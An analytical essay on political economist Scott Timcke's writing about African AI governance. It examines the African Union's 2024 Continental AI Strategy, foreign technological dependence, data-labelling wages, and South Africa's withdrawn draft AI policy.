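# Scott Timcke on African AI governance and the African Union's AI strategy

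## Scott Timcke and the African Union's AI strategy

Scott Timcke is a political economist who writes about who owns, governs and profits from artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa. In July 2024 the African Union (AU), to which all 55 African states belong, adopted the Continental AI Strategy, a non-binding plan for using AI to develop African economies while limiting the harm it might do. Timcke's work covers African dependence on technology that outsiders own and control, the limits this dependence puts on state authority, the capacity of African governments to regulate, and Africa's limited presence in the forums that set global AI rules. The strategy covers these issues too, though the AU mostly treats them as gaps that investment and cooperation can fill.

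### Timcke's career

Timcke studied African politics at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, then pursued his interest in science and technology studies through a PhD at Simon Fraser University in Canada. In an interview for *African Knowledges and Contemporary FinTech in Africa* (University of Leeds, LUCAS), he called himself a comparative historical sociologist of race, class and technology. According to the CV in *Dr. Scott Timcke* (Center for Advanced Internet Studies), he lectured in communication studies at the University of the West Indies from 2016 to 2019 and worked as a research associate at the University of Johannesburg's Centre for Social Change from 2020. Bristol University Press published his second book, *Algorithms and the End of Politics*, in 2021.

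Timcke wrote much of his work on African AI policy while at Research ICT Africa, a Cape Town think tank on digital policy. Tech Policy Press' undated profile, *Scott Timcke*, lists him as a senior research associate there, leading projects on information disorders and on AI risk and cybersecurity. The University of Cape Town's profile, *Dr Scott Timcke*, lists the Johannesburg affiliation and a visiting fellowship at the university's EthicsLab, where he is drafting a book called *AI and Democracy*. It omits Research ICT Africa and is also undated, though the unfinished book suggests it is recent. The two university posts are probably current, but it is unclear whether he still works for the think tank in late 2026.

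### How the AU came to write a strategy

The African Union's AI strategy began in 2019, when African communications ministers meeting at Sharm El Sheikh in Egypt called for a working group on AI to study, among other things, a common African position. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, date the group's first meeting to February 2021 and found little public trace of it for more than a year afterwards. In November 2023 the ministers approved a conceptual framework. The AU's Executive Council, on which all member states sit, then told the AU Commission, the union's secretariat, to speed up work on a full strategy.

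The African Union Commission held online consultations in April 2024, and the *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) was ready for validation by 9 May. The Executive Council adopted the final text at its session in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July. Amani Abou-Zeid, then commissioner for infrastructure and energy, led the work. The acknowledgements in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) credit officials from the regional economic communities (blocs such as ECOWAS in the west and SADC in the south), the African Development Bank and several UN agencies, with UNESCO providing technical support.

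Yilma and Wodajo call the drafting rushed and opaque, and one small difference between the versions fits their complaint. The May draft had a diagram of a "theory of change", an account of how the proposed actions would lead to the intended results. The final version's list of figures has no such diagram, but its glossary still includes the abbreviation for "theory of change".

### What is in it

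The summary lists five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities (electricity, broadband, computing, data and skills), regional and international cooperation, and investment. A later chapter lists six because it counts governance separately. Fifteen action areas fall under these. Several concern adoption by governments, private firms and sectors such as farming, health and education. Others cover start-ups, datasets and computing, skills, research, information integrity, ethical principles, technical safety standards and funding. The last few deal with cooperation within Africa and a larger African role in global AI governance.

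The drafters put internet use on the continent at 40 per cent in 2023, and noted that the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and India dominate AI development. They also warned, among other risks, that AI systems from outside Africa could undermine national sovereignty.

In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori break the approach to governance into five activities. Governments should first apply and amend existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer protection and competition. They should then look for gaps, such as protection for platform workers or rules for public purchases of AI, and write national AI strategies after open consultation. Impact assessments and independent review follow, while African-led research continues alongside. The drafters also want a regional AI ethics board to review applications from research groups that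 plan to build novel, large-scale systems. The board is the closest they come to a continental regulator, but the proposal includes no power to make anyone apply.

The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030, after a preparatory year in 2024. In the first phase, from 2025 to 2026, the AU and its members are to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money, build up staff and create an advisory board. A mid-term review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects begins only in 2028. The implementation chapter has no budget figure.

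Member states have five tasks:

- develop national AI strategies and governance mechanisms;
- train AI specialists and keep them in Africa;
- declare AI a national priority and raise domestic money for it, with the private sector;
- promote AI start-ups and invest in young people's digital skills;
- write flexible regulation for the safety and security problems of advanced systems.

The Commission's own list includes a five-year implementation plan, research on long-term risks and an annual conference on AI safety and security. Foreign development partners also appear, as supporters of African datasets, computing power and skills. The strategy is meant to make the continent less reliant on others but depends partly on their help, a difficulty close to Timcke's concerns.

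### Why it binds no one

Yilma and Wodajo describe a strategy as a long-term plan that may be followed by legislation and institutions but ordinarily creates neither. The wording of the Executive Council's decision is correspondingly mild. After endorsing the text, the Council "requested" that member states support the implementation of the strategy and of the African Digital Compact, a companion policy from the same session. It also requested that their diplomats at the United Nations argue for the African Digital Compact's recommendations in the negotiations over the UN's Global Digital Compact, and that member states take part in global talks on AI governance and promote the strategy there.

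Two of those three requests are about diplomacy, and Yilma and Wodajo conclude that governing AI within Africa was not the main aim. They quote Moussa Faki Mahamat, then head of the AU Commission, telling the Council that the two African texts would serve as "advocacy instruments" in the UN negotiations. Those negotiations ended in September 2024, two months after the Accra session. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (October 2026), Spiniello also treats the strategy as a way for African states to coordinate positions before international talks reach their final stages, though she sees more promise in this.

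The argument explains the hurry well but the contents less well, since a negotiating brief doesn't need a 2030 horizon or a mid-term review. In the foreword, Abou-Zeid also urges governments to "accelerate the domestication of the strategy", and the implementation chapter gives them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for doing so. Domestication normally means passing laws to give effect to a treaty or other regional norms, but here, as Yilma and Wodajo point out, it seems to mean little more than writing a national strategy. They found no clear route from the AU text to a continental treaty or to softer common rules.

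A treaty might not have achieved much more. In 2014 the AU adopted the Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity, personal data and electronic commerce. It needed fifteen ratifications to take effect and got the fifteenth only in 2023. Akana and King'ori think its influence has been limited as a result. Such treaties bind only the states that ratify them, and most AU members had not ratified this one.

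The AU can advise governments, bring them together, draft model laws for them to adapt, look for funding and publish comparisons of their progress. It cannot require governments to pass an AI law, fund a regulator or even write a strategy.

### The development agency's white paper and roadmap

The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has a separate set of AI policy documents. They are easy to confuse with the AU's strategy, partly because the agency's roadmap is labelled a "Continental Strategy" on its credits page.

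AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024) is a white paper that presents policy options for discussion. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) supported the work. According to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, AUDA-NEPAD launched the paper with a first roadmap, then spent months collecting comments from policymakers, funders, technology companies and academics. In March 2024, the digital policy group CIPESA (2024) expected the white paper to bring some coherence to scattered national efforts. A separate white paper covers AI and work, and Digital Policy Alert's *African Union Development Agency adopted White Paper for AI* dates it to 4 June 2024.

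The final roadmap followed in February 2025, seven months after the Accra session. AUDA-NEPAD presents it as a "complementary resource" that turns the strategy's high-level policy into practical steps. Its short-term milestones run from 2025 to 2027 and its medium-term ones from 2028 to 2030. Yilma and Wodajo criticize it for offering only high-level recommendations on governance.

The AU most likely produced both because two groups of ministers had assigned work to two different parts of it. The Commission's infrastructure and energy department wrote the strategy, which grew out of the communications ministers' request in 2019. AUDA-NEPAD worked through a panel of scientists, the High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies. The Commission's chair had appointed the panel in 2016 after a call from the committee responsible for education, science and technology. The panel and AUDA-NEPAD published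 a report on AI in 2021. When news came in 2022 that they were drafting a continental strategy, Yilma and Wodajo could not tell whether this was part of the communications ministers' process or a separate one.

The strategy and the roadmap still overlap. The strategy includes an advisory board, a progress dashboard and a regional fund for responsible AI, while the roadmap has an advisory council, a monitoring dashboard and an AI investment fund. Running two nearly identical sets of institutions and tools would be an odd use of scarce money and staff, and neither document has a clear plan for merging them.

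### What has happened since

In April 2025 the AU described its five-year implementation plan as already in operation. In a statement carried by Future Media News (2025), Commission chair Mahmoud Ali Youssouf said AUDA-NEPAD and other AU institutions were actively helping member states with work such as building AI into national development plans, keeping skilled people in Africa and drawing up legal safeguards. These are aims, and they do not show how much help any government received.

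The largest political event was a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025, which produced the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its signatories said it aligned with the AU strategy and with an older blueprint from Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. Munga and Quansah (2025), in *Understanding Africa’s AI Governance Landscape*, count 49 countries among its backers, along with the AU and Smart Africa. The declaration made commitments on talent, data, infrastructure, markets, investment, governance and institutional cooperation, and announced an Africa AI Council and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. For comparison, Munga and Quansah cite estimates that the continent needs more than $7 billion to make up its shortfalls in data, computing and skills. When they wrote in September 2025, no details of the fund had emerged.

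A month after Kigali, the AU Commission, the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa with participants from over 40 African countries (African Union, 2025). Regional blocs are also working on AI strategies. Whitehead (2026) reported in *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States* that the eastern and southern African trade bloc would begin consultations in Kenya and Zambia. He also reported, in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, that a draft strategy for the East African Community was before ministers by mid-November 2026.

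The most measurable result is the number of national strategies. When the AU adopted its own strategy, the annex listed six countries with a stand-alone document: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. On 11 September 2025, Munga and Quansah counted fifteen national documents: twelve strategies and three policies. That is a little over a quarter of the AU's members and the latest exact figure. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u say only that there were "over a dozen" by June 2026, starting with Mauritius in 2018.

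The true figure for December 2026 is probably higher. In November, Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles to guide its 2026–2030 strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). Gabon was finalising a strategy for the same years after officials and development partners had reviewed the draft (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). South Africa, however, withdrew its draft policy in April 2026 and is missing from the World Bank's map of national strategies (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*).

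It is hard to tell how much of the increase the AU caused. The three plans covered in *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* share the AU's priorities of infrastructure, data and skills, and Williams (2026) presents them as countries putting continental guidance into practice. But Rwanda published its policy in 2023, a year before the AU strategy existed, and Akana and King'ori found the same principles in several other national documents that predate the strategy. Governments may well have been converging anyway because the same international guidelines and advisers influenced them.

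No official progress review had been found by 5 December 2026, when the first phase was almost over. The OECD's policy entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), updated in May, still describes both the 2027 review and an African AI readiness index as planned, though it may only be paraphrasing the AU's 2024 text.

### Timcke's writings on AI

Timcke's direct remarks on the strategy are brief. They are scattered through columns, policy briefs and essays, some with co-authors, and no long commentary on it by him is known. Most of what his work implies about the strategy has to come from his wider arguments. Besides his writing for Research ICT Africa, these include the 2021 book and three essays that Africa Is Country's *Scott Timcke* lists:

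- April 2021: "Machine wars", on AI in warfare in West Africa and at other American military outposts.
- 2021: *Algorithms and the End of Politics*.
- April 2023: "The valley is getting wider and deeper", on whether AI will serve human rights or private property and exploitation.
- July 2026: "The stories shaping Africa's AI future", with Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, on competing ways of describing AI in Africa, from the hope that new technology will let countries skip stages of industrial development to warnings of a new extraction economy.

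## Dependence on foreign technology and the limits of sovereignty

Timcke argues in several short texts that AI could make Africa more dependent on outsiders. In *Towards Tech Self-Determination* (December 2024), he wrote that Africa imports almost all of its digital technology. The imports come with technical codes, standards and specifications, which he calls "a kind of shadow regulation" because they limit how much direct control Africans have over the systems they use.

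Timcke gives no example, but one might be a tax office that buys foreign software. The office also takes on the software's file formats, security requirements and update schedule. Everything it buys later has to work with these, so local firms that want to sell to it have to comply with them too. These requirements constrain people much as a law would, although no parliament voted for them.

In August 2025 Timcke wrote in *African media must follow the money and treat AI as a story* that a handful of global companies dominate AI development. African workers earn $1 to $3 an hour labelling images for products such as self-driving cars, but have no place in the more profitable parts of the industry. If this is right, adopting more AI could send more money and data abroad and make more public services depend on systems that outsiders control. Timcke presents this as a danger rather than a certainty,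 since he thinks the continent could still develop "genuine technological sovereignty".

The import figure proves little by itself, because few countries make their own chips, operating systems and leading AI models, and a buyer with several suppliers may be in a comfortable position. The argument depends more on how hard it is to switch suppliers and on who keeps the income.

Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University (misprinted as "Jani" in the byline) finds in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026) that US firms dominate applications and operating systems, while Chinese firms sell most of the phones and build much of the infrastructure. European law shapes many of the rules. African companies such as Safaricom and MTN run phone and internet services, but with foreign equipment, finance and expertise. Moloto (2026), in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*, reports that foreign vendors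 supply 80 to 90 per cent of Africa's cloud computing services, which let customers rent storage and processing over the internet.

Africa's dependence on foreign technology extends beyond Silicon Valley. Gulf states are also buying influence through AI infrastructure, according to Africa Confidential's *Who governs Africa’s algorithms?* (2026). Competition between suppliers might give African governments some bargaining power.

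### What data labellers earn

Research ICT Africa's *Why African media oversight of AI matters for the G20* traces the $1 to $3 figure to a brief that Timcke wrote with Zara Schroeder. Recent evidence from East Africa mostly fits that range. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, assessed Sama, a labelling firm with over 3,000 workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest monthly salaries to about $238 in Kenya, $247 in the Ugandan city of Gulu and $266 in Kampala. At 45 hours a week, that is roughly $1.20 to $1.40 an hour. The pay is above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of a living wage, partly because Sama left workers' dependants out when it calculated food costs.

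The best evidence on who keeps the income comes from a CBS News report on one contract. Kenyan workers earned $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax, while documents showed that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker. The workers therefore received less than a sixth of the price. The rest went to Sama, a Californian company, which had to pay for managers, offices and equipment out of it.

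Pay varies much more on online platforms. AFP (2025) found one platform offering $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology, while another paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. A Kenyan labeller interviewed in WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* earned $10 to $20 an hour when he joined a platform in 2020, but his pay fell as more people signed up.

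Workers surveyed for WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reported earning an average of around $200 in the previous month from their main platform or employer. The survey had only 57 voluntary responses and did not adjust the average for hours worked, so it can't confirm an hourly rate. The timing may also have affected the answers, because Meta had just ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 Kenyan workers had lost their jobs.

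Timcke's range of hourly wages therefore fairly describes basic outsourced labelling in Kenya and Uganda, but it is not an average for the continent. An hourly wage also doesn't reflect all the harm that dependence does to these workers, since a single client abroad could end so many jobs at once.

### Why data centre figures differ

Published figures for Africa's share of the world's data centres range from 0.02 per cent to almost 2 per cent, partly because some writers count buildings and others measure how much computing equipment the buildings can support. The African Union's drafters counted buildings, and put Africa's share at 1.8 per cent of 5,364 larger data centres in 2023. They estimated that the continent was meeting only about a tenth of its own demand.

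Forus' *The legislative surge and its limits* gives a newer count of about 223 sites out of more than 11,800 in mid-2025. That is 1.9 per cent, although the paper reports it as "less than 0.02 percent", apparently because someone mistook the fraction 0.019 for a percentage.

Measured by capacity, Africa's share of the world's data centres is lower. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Pushing Back from Big Tech*, a Rest of World report from May that iAfrica republished, cites a World Economic Forum estimate of less than 1 per cent, for a continent with 18 per cent of the world's people. African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025) appears to apply the same estimate to the number of data centres, which conflicts with the building count, though that count is probably correct. Together, the building and capacity shares suggest that the average African data centre has at most about half the capacity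 of the average data centre worldwide.

For AI, capacity is a better measure than the number of data centres, because one very large site can do more than dozens of small ones. But capacity doesn't show who owns the machines or whether they are suitable for AI. According to The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025), only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres, and the United States and China have over 90 per cent of them.

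Some African governments now share Timcke's worry. Bhattacharya reports that Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have released draft AI policies since January 2025 that treat dependence on US technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta) as a threat to security and sovereignty. South Africa's draft did the same, but the government withdrew it in April 2026 after the AI tools used to help write it had invented citations. These four countries have the continent's biggest technology economies, so the problem is presumably at least as serious in most smaller ones.

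### Eight frames for AI in Africa

In a later essay, *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (Africa Is Country, 2026), Timcke and Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh ask how such dependence gets overlooked. They describe eight frames, or ways of describing AI in Africa that draw attention to some people and problems and away from others: African renaissance, vulnerability, anti-colonial, sovereignty, Ubuntu (an African ethics of community and mutual dependence), linguistic justice, market pragmatist and frugal innovator. They argue that the choice of frame matters because institutions end up serving whatever the dominant frames draw attention to.

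In the **African renaissance** frame, AI lets Africa leapfrog traditional industry, the slow route to prosperity. The central figure is the government planner who delivers growth and inclusion. Nyamnjoh and Timcke find this frame in the AU strategy. They object that it leaves out the "debt, infrastructural dependence, uneven ownership" that make a shortcut so attractive, and the possibility that AI will deepen existing inequalities.

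The anti-colonial frame is closest to Timcke's dependence argument. In this frame, Africa already supplies the AI economy with minerals, labour and data, while owners elsewhere take most of the value. It focuses on the workers and communities who lose out. Getting Africa "ready" for AI won't solve the main problem on this view, because the continent joined the AI economy long ago on poor terms.

But Nyamnjoh and Timcke warn that this frame can obscure differences within Africa and understate Africans' agency. The warning applies to Timcke's own column, which compares the AI economy to older patterns of resource extraction. Bhattacharya reports that Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia recently rejected US-linked health agreements that would have moved citizens' data abroad. Kenyan data workers have formed associations and taken large technology companies to court. Jili describes African states as negotiating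 and shaping the technology they adopt, though within limits they did not choose.

The **sovereignty** frame is about authority over infrastructure, public purchasing, standards and rules. It centres on the state, and the essay's example is South Africa's National Data and Cloud Computing Policy. Nyamnjoh and Timcke doubt that the state will always use this authority to free people. A bill in Kenya supports their doubt. According to Fairwork, Kenya's parliament was considering a bill in 2025 that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations, and 35 workers went to court to challenge it. Passing such a law would be an exercise of national sovereignty, but it would leave data labellers with less protection.

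The **market pragmatist** frame presents Africa as a set of markets that need common rules. The essay's example is the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area. The frame centres on investors, firms and regulators, and its promised benefit is easier trade across borders. It gives less attention to labour, ownership and democratic accountability. Nyamnjoh and Timcke argue that common rules are never merely technical, because they can favour some companies over others.

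That warning is fair, but common rules could also help African firms. Without them, a start-up in Dakar might have to meet dozens of different sets of requirements to sell across the continent. A foreign cloud company with lawyers in every large market has less need of common rules, though it may be better placed to take advantage of them.

### Testing the charge against the strategy

The leapfrogging label, which implies skipping industry altogether, fits the AU strategy only loosely. The strategy states that AI could help foster industrialisation, and it calls for companies to adopt AI in ways that suit each country's existing industries. The word "leapfrogging" does not seem to appear in it, and the essay's link for the term leads to an AUDA-NEPAD page instead.

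The African Union's AI strategy is similarly optimistic. Its mission includes "cultural renaissance", and it repeats an estimate that AI could be worth as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa, which it equates with 6 per cent of the continent's GDP. But elsewhere it puts Africa's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion equal to 44 per cent. The strategy also acknowledges that evidence on AI's economic and social impact in Africa is lacking.

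The criticism about debt is correct. The strategy covers ways to raise money at length, from domestic budgets to a regional fund, but it does not discuss whether indebted governments can afford the data centres, electricity and training it recommends.

The charge about infrastructural dependence is only partly right. The African Union's AI strategy notes the shortage of data centres and warns that foreign AI might undermine national sovereignty. It also calls for AI development to rely mainly on African investment "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". But it mostly treats dependence as a shortage of equipment and skills. It recommends partnerships with private companies to gain access to advanced AI, without explaining how a government might later leave such a partnership.

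The drafters paid less attention to ownership. They observed that most data on Africans is now available to "a handful of companies", and suggested seeking money from firms that profit from such data. They also made relevant points about competition law and platform workers. But their detailed recommendations on data are about collecting, sharing and protecting it, and they offered no plan for giving Africans a larger stake in the companies, platforms or models that make money from it.

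The strategy mentions both dependence and ownership, though a strict reading of the essay would suggest that it hides them. It then builds most of its programme around something else. This would also explain why Timcke was kinder in August 2025, when he wrote that the AU strategy recognised what was at stake in the choice between extraction and sovereignty. The strategy does recognise the problem briefly, which is much easier than organising its fifteen areas of action around it.

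Others have reached similar conclusions. Just Security's *Africa’s AI Strategies Cannot Say No* criticises the AU and several governments for organising their plans around "development" while failing to protect people. Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, argues that the AU strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria copy outside governance models with little adaptation. The AU drafters named European, Canadian and British rules as practices to consider, but they also wanted models that member states could adapt to their own needs.

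### Authority without control

Nyamnjoh and Timcke write of the sovereignty frame, "Declaring authority is not the same as possessing material control". Suppose, for example, that a health ministry requires patient data to remain under national authority and stores the records on its own servers in the capital. It also offers nurses an AI assistant that runs on a foreign company's cloud and uses a model from another foreign developer. When a nurse asks about a patient, part of the record goes abroad for processing.

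This isn't far-fetched. Bhattacharya quotes an adviser in Nigeria who sees governments leaning towards exactly this split, with storage at home and processing abroad, because they lack the infrastructure to do both. Control of the ministry's service would look roughly like this:

| Part of the service | Who can change it? | Who can inspect it? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy | The government | The government, courts and public | The government |
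| Stored records | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry |
| Foreign cloud | The cloud company | The cloud company; the ministry where its contract allows | The cloud company; the ministry can stop using it |
| Imported model | The developer | The developer; the ministry can test its answers | The developer; the ministry can stop using it |

The ministry can end the service at any time, but it can't guarantee that it will continue. The developer might retire the version the ministry tested or raise the price. If the nurses rely on the assistant and no substitute is ready, the ministry's power to end the service is of little use. This is the clearest way adoption could deepen dependence, as Timcke fears.

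The African Technology Policy Studies Network points out that data hosted abroad often falls under foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act. That act lets American authorities demand data from American providers. Forus notes that governments still claim legal sovereignty over data that has physically left their territory.

In April 2026 a roundtable at a UN conference of African ministers in Morocco backed storing, processing and governing African data on the continent, according to allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026). Storage is the easiest of the three, while processing needs computing capacity that most African countries lack. Building data centres locally may not be enough to secure sovereignty, since some North African states have hired outside companies to manage theirs. Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted by Bhattacharya, warns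 that such arrangements can leave a government tied to one vendor.

The ministry would have more control with a model it could download and run on its own servers. Its engineers could modify the model, and the developer could not simply switch it off. The ministry would still need imported chips and enough skilled staff to maintain the system. A government can therefore have a good deal of control over one part of a service and almost none over another.

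### Bargaining and outside money

Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance and contributed to the AU strategy, thinks digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains". In her comments to Bhattacharya, she recommends stronger control over sensitive data, better rules for public purchasing, local infrastructure and skills, datasets in African languages, and clearer accountability for foreign providers. Her centre has ties to some of those providers. The table of contents of its report lists projects under the headings "Google" and "Meta".

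Adams's view still seems more realistic for most governments in the near term. In the invented case, a better contract could give the ministry a right to audit the cloud service, notice before the model changes, and help moving to another supplier. The ministry would not own any more of the technology, but it could realistically switch suppliers. Timcke does not call for self-sufficiency in his texts on dependence, so he and Adams may not disagree much. His argument does suggest a limit to her approach, because a government can win much better terms while most of the profit still goes abroad.

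Bargaining also takes leverage, and African states often compete with one another to host AI investment. Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute told Bhattacharya that no single African country has enough demand to justify building alone. Yet coordination is difficult and governments have little trust in one another, so they have an incentive to make separate deals. Refusing a company's terms can also delay investment. Microsoft and the technology company G42 wanted Kenya's government to commit to buying computing power from their planned $1 billion data centre. When the government held back, the project stalled.

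Building local capacity doesn't necessarily end dependence on foreign technology. Jili found that projects meant to strengthen Kenya's digital sovereignty rely on foreign capital, infrastructure and expertise. Training schemes bring global technology firms into public institutions and prepare many workers for the lower-paid end of the industry. Bhattacharya reports similar dependence elsewhere. The African company Cassava launched an AI computing centre in South Africa with Nvidia, and several open-source African AI projects receive grants from Meta and run on Google's cloud.

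Jili's finding is a serious objection to sovereignty programmes, but outside money doesn't always bring outside control. A university that uses a grant to buy and run its own servers can keep using them when the grant ends, whereas one that receives free credits on a company's cloud comes to rely on that service and eventually has to pay for it.

The proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund raises the same question on a much larger scale. Its targets include infrastructure, training, start-ups and 12,000 Nvidia processors for centres in Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, South Africa and Morocco. African-owned centres could give governments and researchers more control over where their data goes and which models they run, but the centres would still have to buy new chips from Nvidia or one of its few rivals. More than a year after the Kigali summit, Bhattacharya's report named no contributors and gave no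 amount raised, so it was still unclear who would own the centres or what conditions would come with the money.

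## Whether African states can make AI rules work

Even a government with its own data centres and AI models would need officials who could enforce rules on AI. Regulatory capacity includes clear responsibility, money, expertise, coordination between ministries, and scrutiny from outside government.

To enforce a law that makes banks explain why an AI system turned down a loan, an agency needs the power to demand the bank's records and the money to pursue the case. Its staff must understand the system well enough to recognise a bad explanation. The banking and data protection regulators must agree on which of them will act, or each may leave it to the other. If neither regulator acts, a journalist, court or member of parliament has to notice.

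### South Africa's 2024 framework

Timcke's most detailed treatment of these problems is an article about his own country, written with two colleagues at Research ICT Africa. In August 2024, South Africa's communications department published a National AI Policy Framework, intended as the first step towards a full policy or an AI act. *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework* (Timcke, Schroeder and Haller, 2024) reviewed the framework that November, but misdates it to 2025.

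They praised its commitment to basing policy on evidence and measurable results. They also liked its emphasis on "public value", meaning improving public services and reducing inequality rather than maximising profit, and wanted officials to make it central to the document.

Their main criticisms were about institutions. Officials had not assigned specific responsibilities or explained how sectors would coordinate. They had proposed a platform of interested groups to guide the work, but had not settled who would belong to it or how it would make decisions. Budgets were already strained, and it was unclear who would pay for new structures. The authors also wanted closer links to trade policy, competition policy and the country's existing development plans.

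Other criticisms were economic. The framework included plans for wider internet coverage, but Research ICT Africa's household surveys had found that cost was one of the main barriers to getting online, and wider coverage does little for families that can't afford data. Another criticism was that officials had overlooked how far American, European and Chinese firms control AI hardware, and how a conflict over Taiwan might affect supplies.

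Timcke and colleagues recommended debating institutional models early, setting targets for investment in training and retaining specialists, and regulating different kinds of AI differently. They also proposed trade agreements to secure long-term access to hardware, which would make dependence on foreign suppliers safer but wouldn't end it. They did not choose an institutional model or estimate what one would cost.

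The article contains one of Timcke's passing references to the AU strategy, listing it among several African and international documents that South Africa should take into account. The list supports the point that a country seeking global influence has to take part in international forums.

### The draft policy and its withdrawal

The full draft took another 20 months. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies released its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) for public comment on 10 April 2026. About two weeks later, the news site News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April.

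Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of what officials told parliament a month later. Two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. The department's director-general traced the references to a document from Chile that staff had translated from Spanish, but she would not confirm that the fictitious references came from that document. Experts News24 consulted thought an AI tool had probably invented them. It is still unclear which tool did so, or at what stage.

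Members of parliament worried that the two officials might be scapegoats, ITWeb reported. Malatsi accepted that the department had a "systems challenge" as well as a problem with individuals, because it had no procedure for catching undisclosed AI use or false references. When the committee asked whether government had the capability to lead AI policy, he said it did not.

Malatsi appointed seven outside experts, including Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, to review the draft without pay. *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the panel can recommend changes and find real sources to replace the fictitious ones, but the department will still write the policy. Malatsi hopes his staff will learn from the panel. Volunteers may be enough to fix one document, but a regulator needs paid experts on its staff every year.

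The timetable has since slipped. In May the department planned to take a new draft to Cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that by September Malatsi was promising only to get it to Cabinet by the end of March. Public comment will follow, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

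The latest known development came in late November, when officials working on the rewrite told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) also reports that the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI act. More than two years after the framework, South Africa has no AI policy and no draft open for comment.

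### How the 2024 criticisms hold up

The concern about money has held up best. The drafters left securing funds for the new institutions to the second year of a three-year plan, and Tech Labari found no budget figure for any of those institutions. The drafters also planned to complete the policy in the first year, 2025/26, but they published the draft ten days after that financial year ended.

The department first named too few institutions to take responsibility, then proposed perhaps too many. McLeod (2026), in *South Africa’s draft AI policy is a bureaucrat’s dream*, counted seven new institutions, including a national commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority. These would join existing regulators for telecoms, competition and personal information. A legal commentary, Afriwise's *Speak Now or Forever Hold Your Peace*, warned of overlap, turf disputes and "diluted accountability".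 The drafters proposed a forum to coordinate the regulators, but the commentary found the division of authority still vague.

The drafters did more to address the other criticisms. They included the Competition Commission in their proposed forum and linked the policy to the National Development Plan and the AU strategy. They acknowledged that cost keeps many South Africans offline. They also proposed supercomputing facilities and, according to CADE's *South Africa proposes AI policy with new oversight bodies and investment measures*, raised concerns about reliance on foreign technology. It would therefore be unfair to repeat the 2024 complaints about affordability and hardware unchanged, although recognising these problems does not guarantee funding to fix them.

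None of these criticisms explains the withdrawal. Timcke and his co-authors worried mostly about the institutions that would carry out the policy, but the people writing it had already failed. The department was clearly responsible for the draft, and checking 67 references takes little work. The draft also failed in its use of evidence, which Timcke and his co-authors had singled out as a strength of the framework.

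Outside scrutiny worked much better than internal review. The organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi on 24 April about problems with the draft, and News24 published its findings the next day. The department and the Cabinet had both approved the draft without noticing the fictitious references.

### Journalists as part of oversight

Timcke and Schroeder argued for this kind of scrutiny in a 2025 brief for the Media20, a media initiative that ran alongside South Africa's G20 presidency. They wrote that a few global companies hold power that national regulators struggle to control, so independent journalists are essential to watching how AI spreads in Africa. But many reporters treat AI as a technology story and miss the politics. A reporter covering a new government chatbot, for instance, might describe its features without asking who won the contract or who answers for its mistakes.

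According to Research ICT Africa, the brief asked the G20 for four things:

- standards for transparency in AI governance;
- support for independent oversight of AI;
- promotion of African AI tools;
- stronger protection for media freedom.

When Schroeder presented the brief, she also called for impact assessments of AI in the public sector. Research ICT Africa's *Shifting AI from tech talk to power politics* reports that her proposals for funding the media included a share of platforms' revenue, digital taxes and independent money for investigative reporting.

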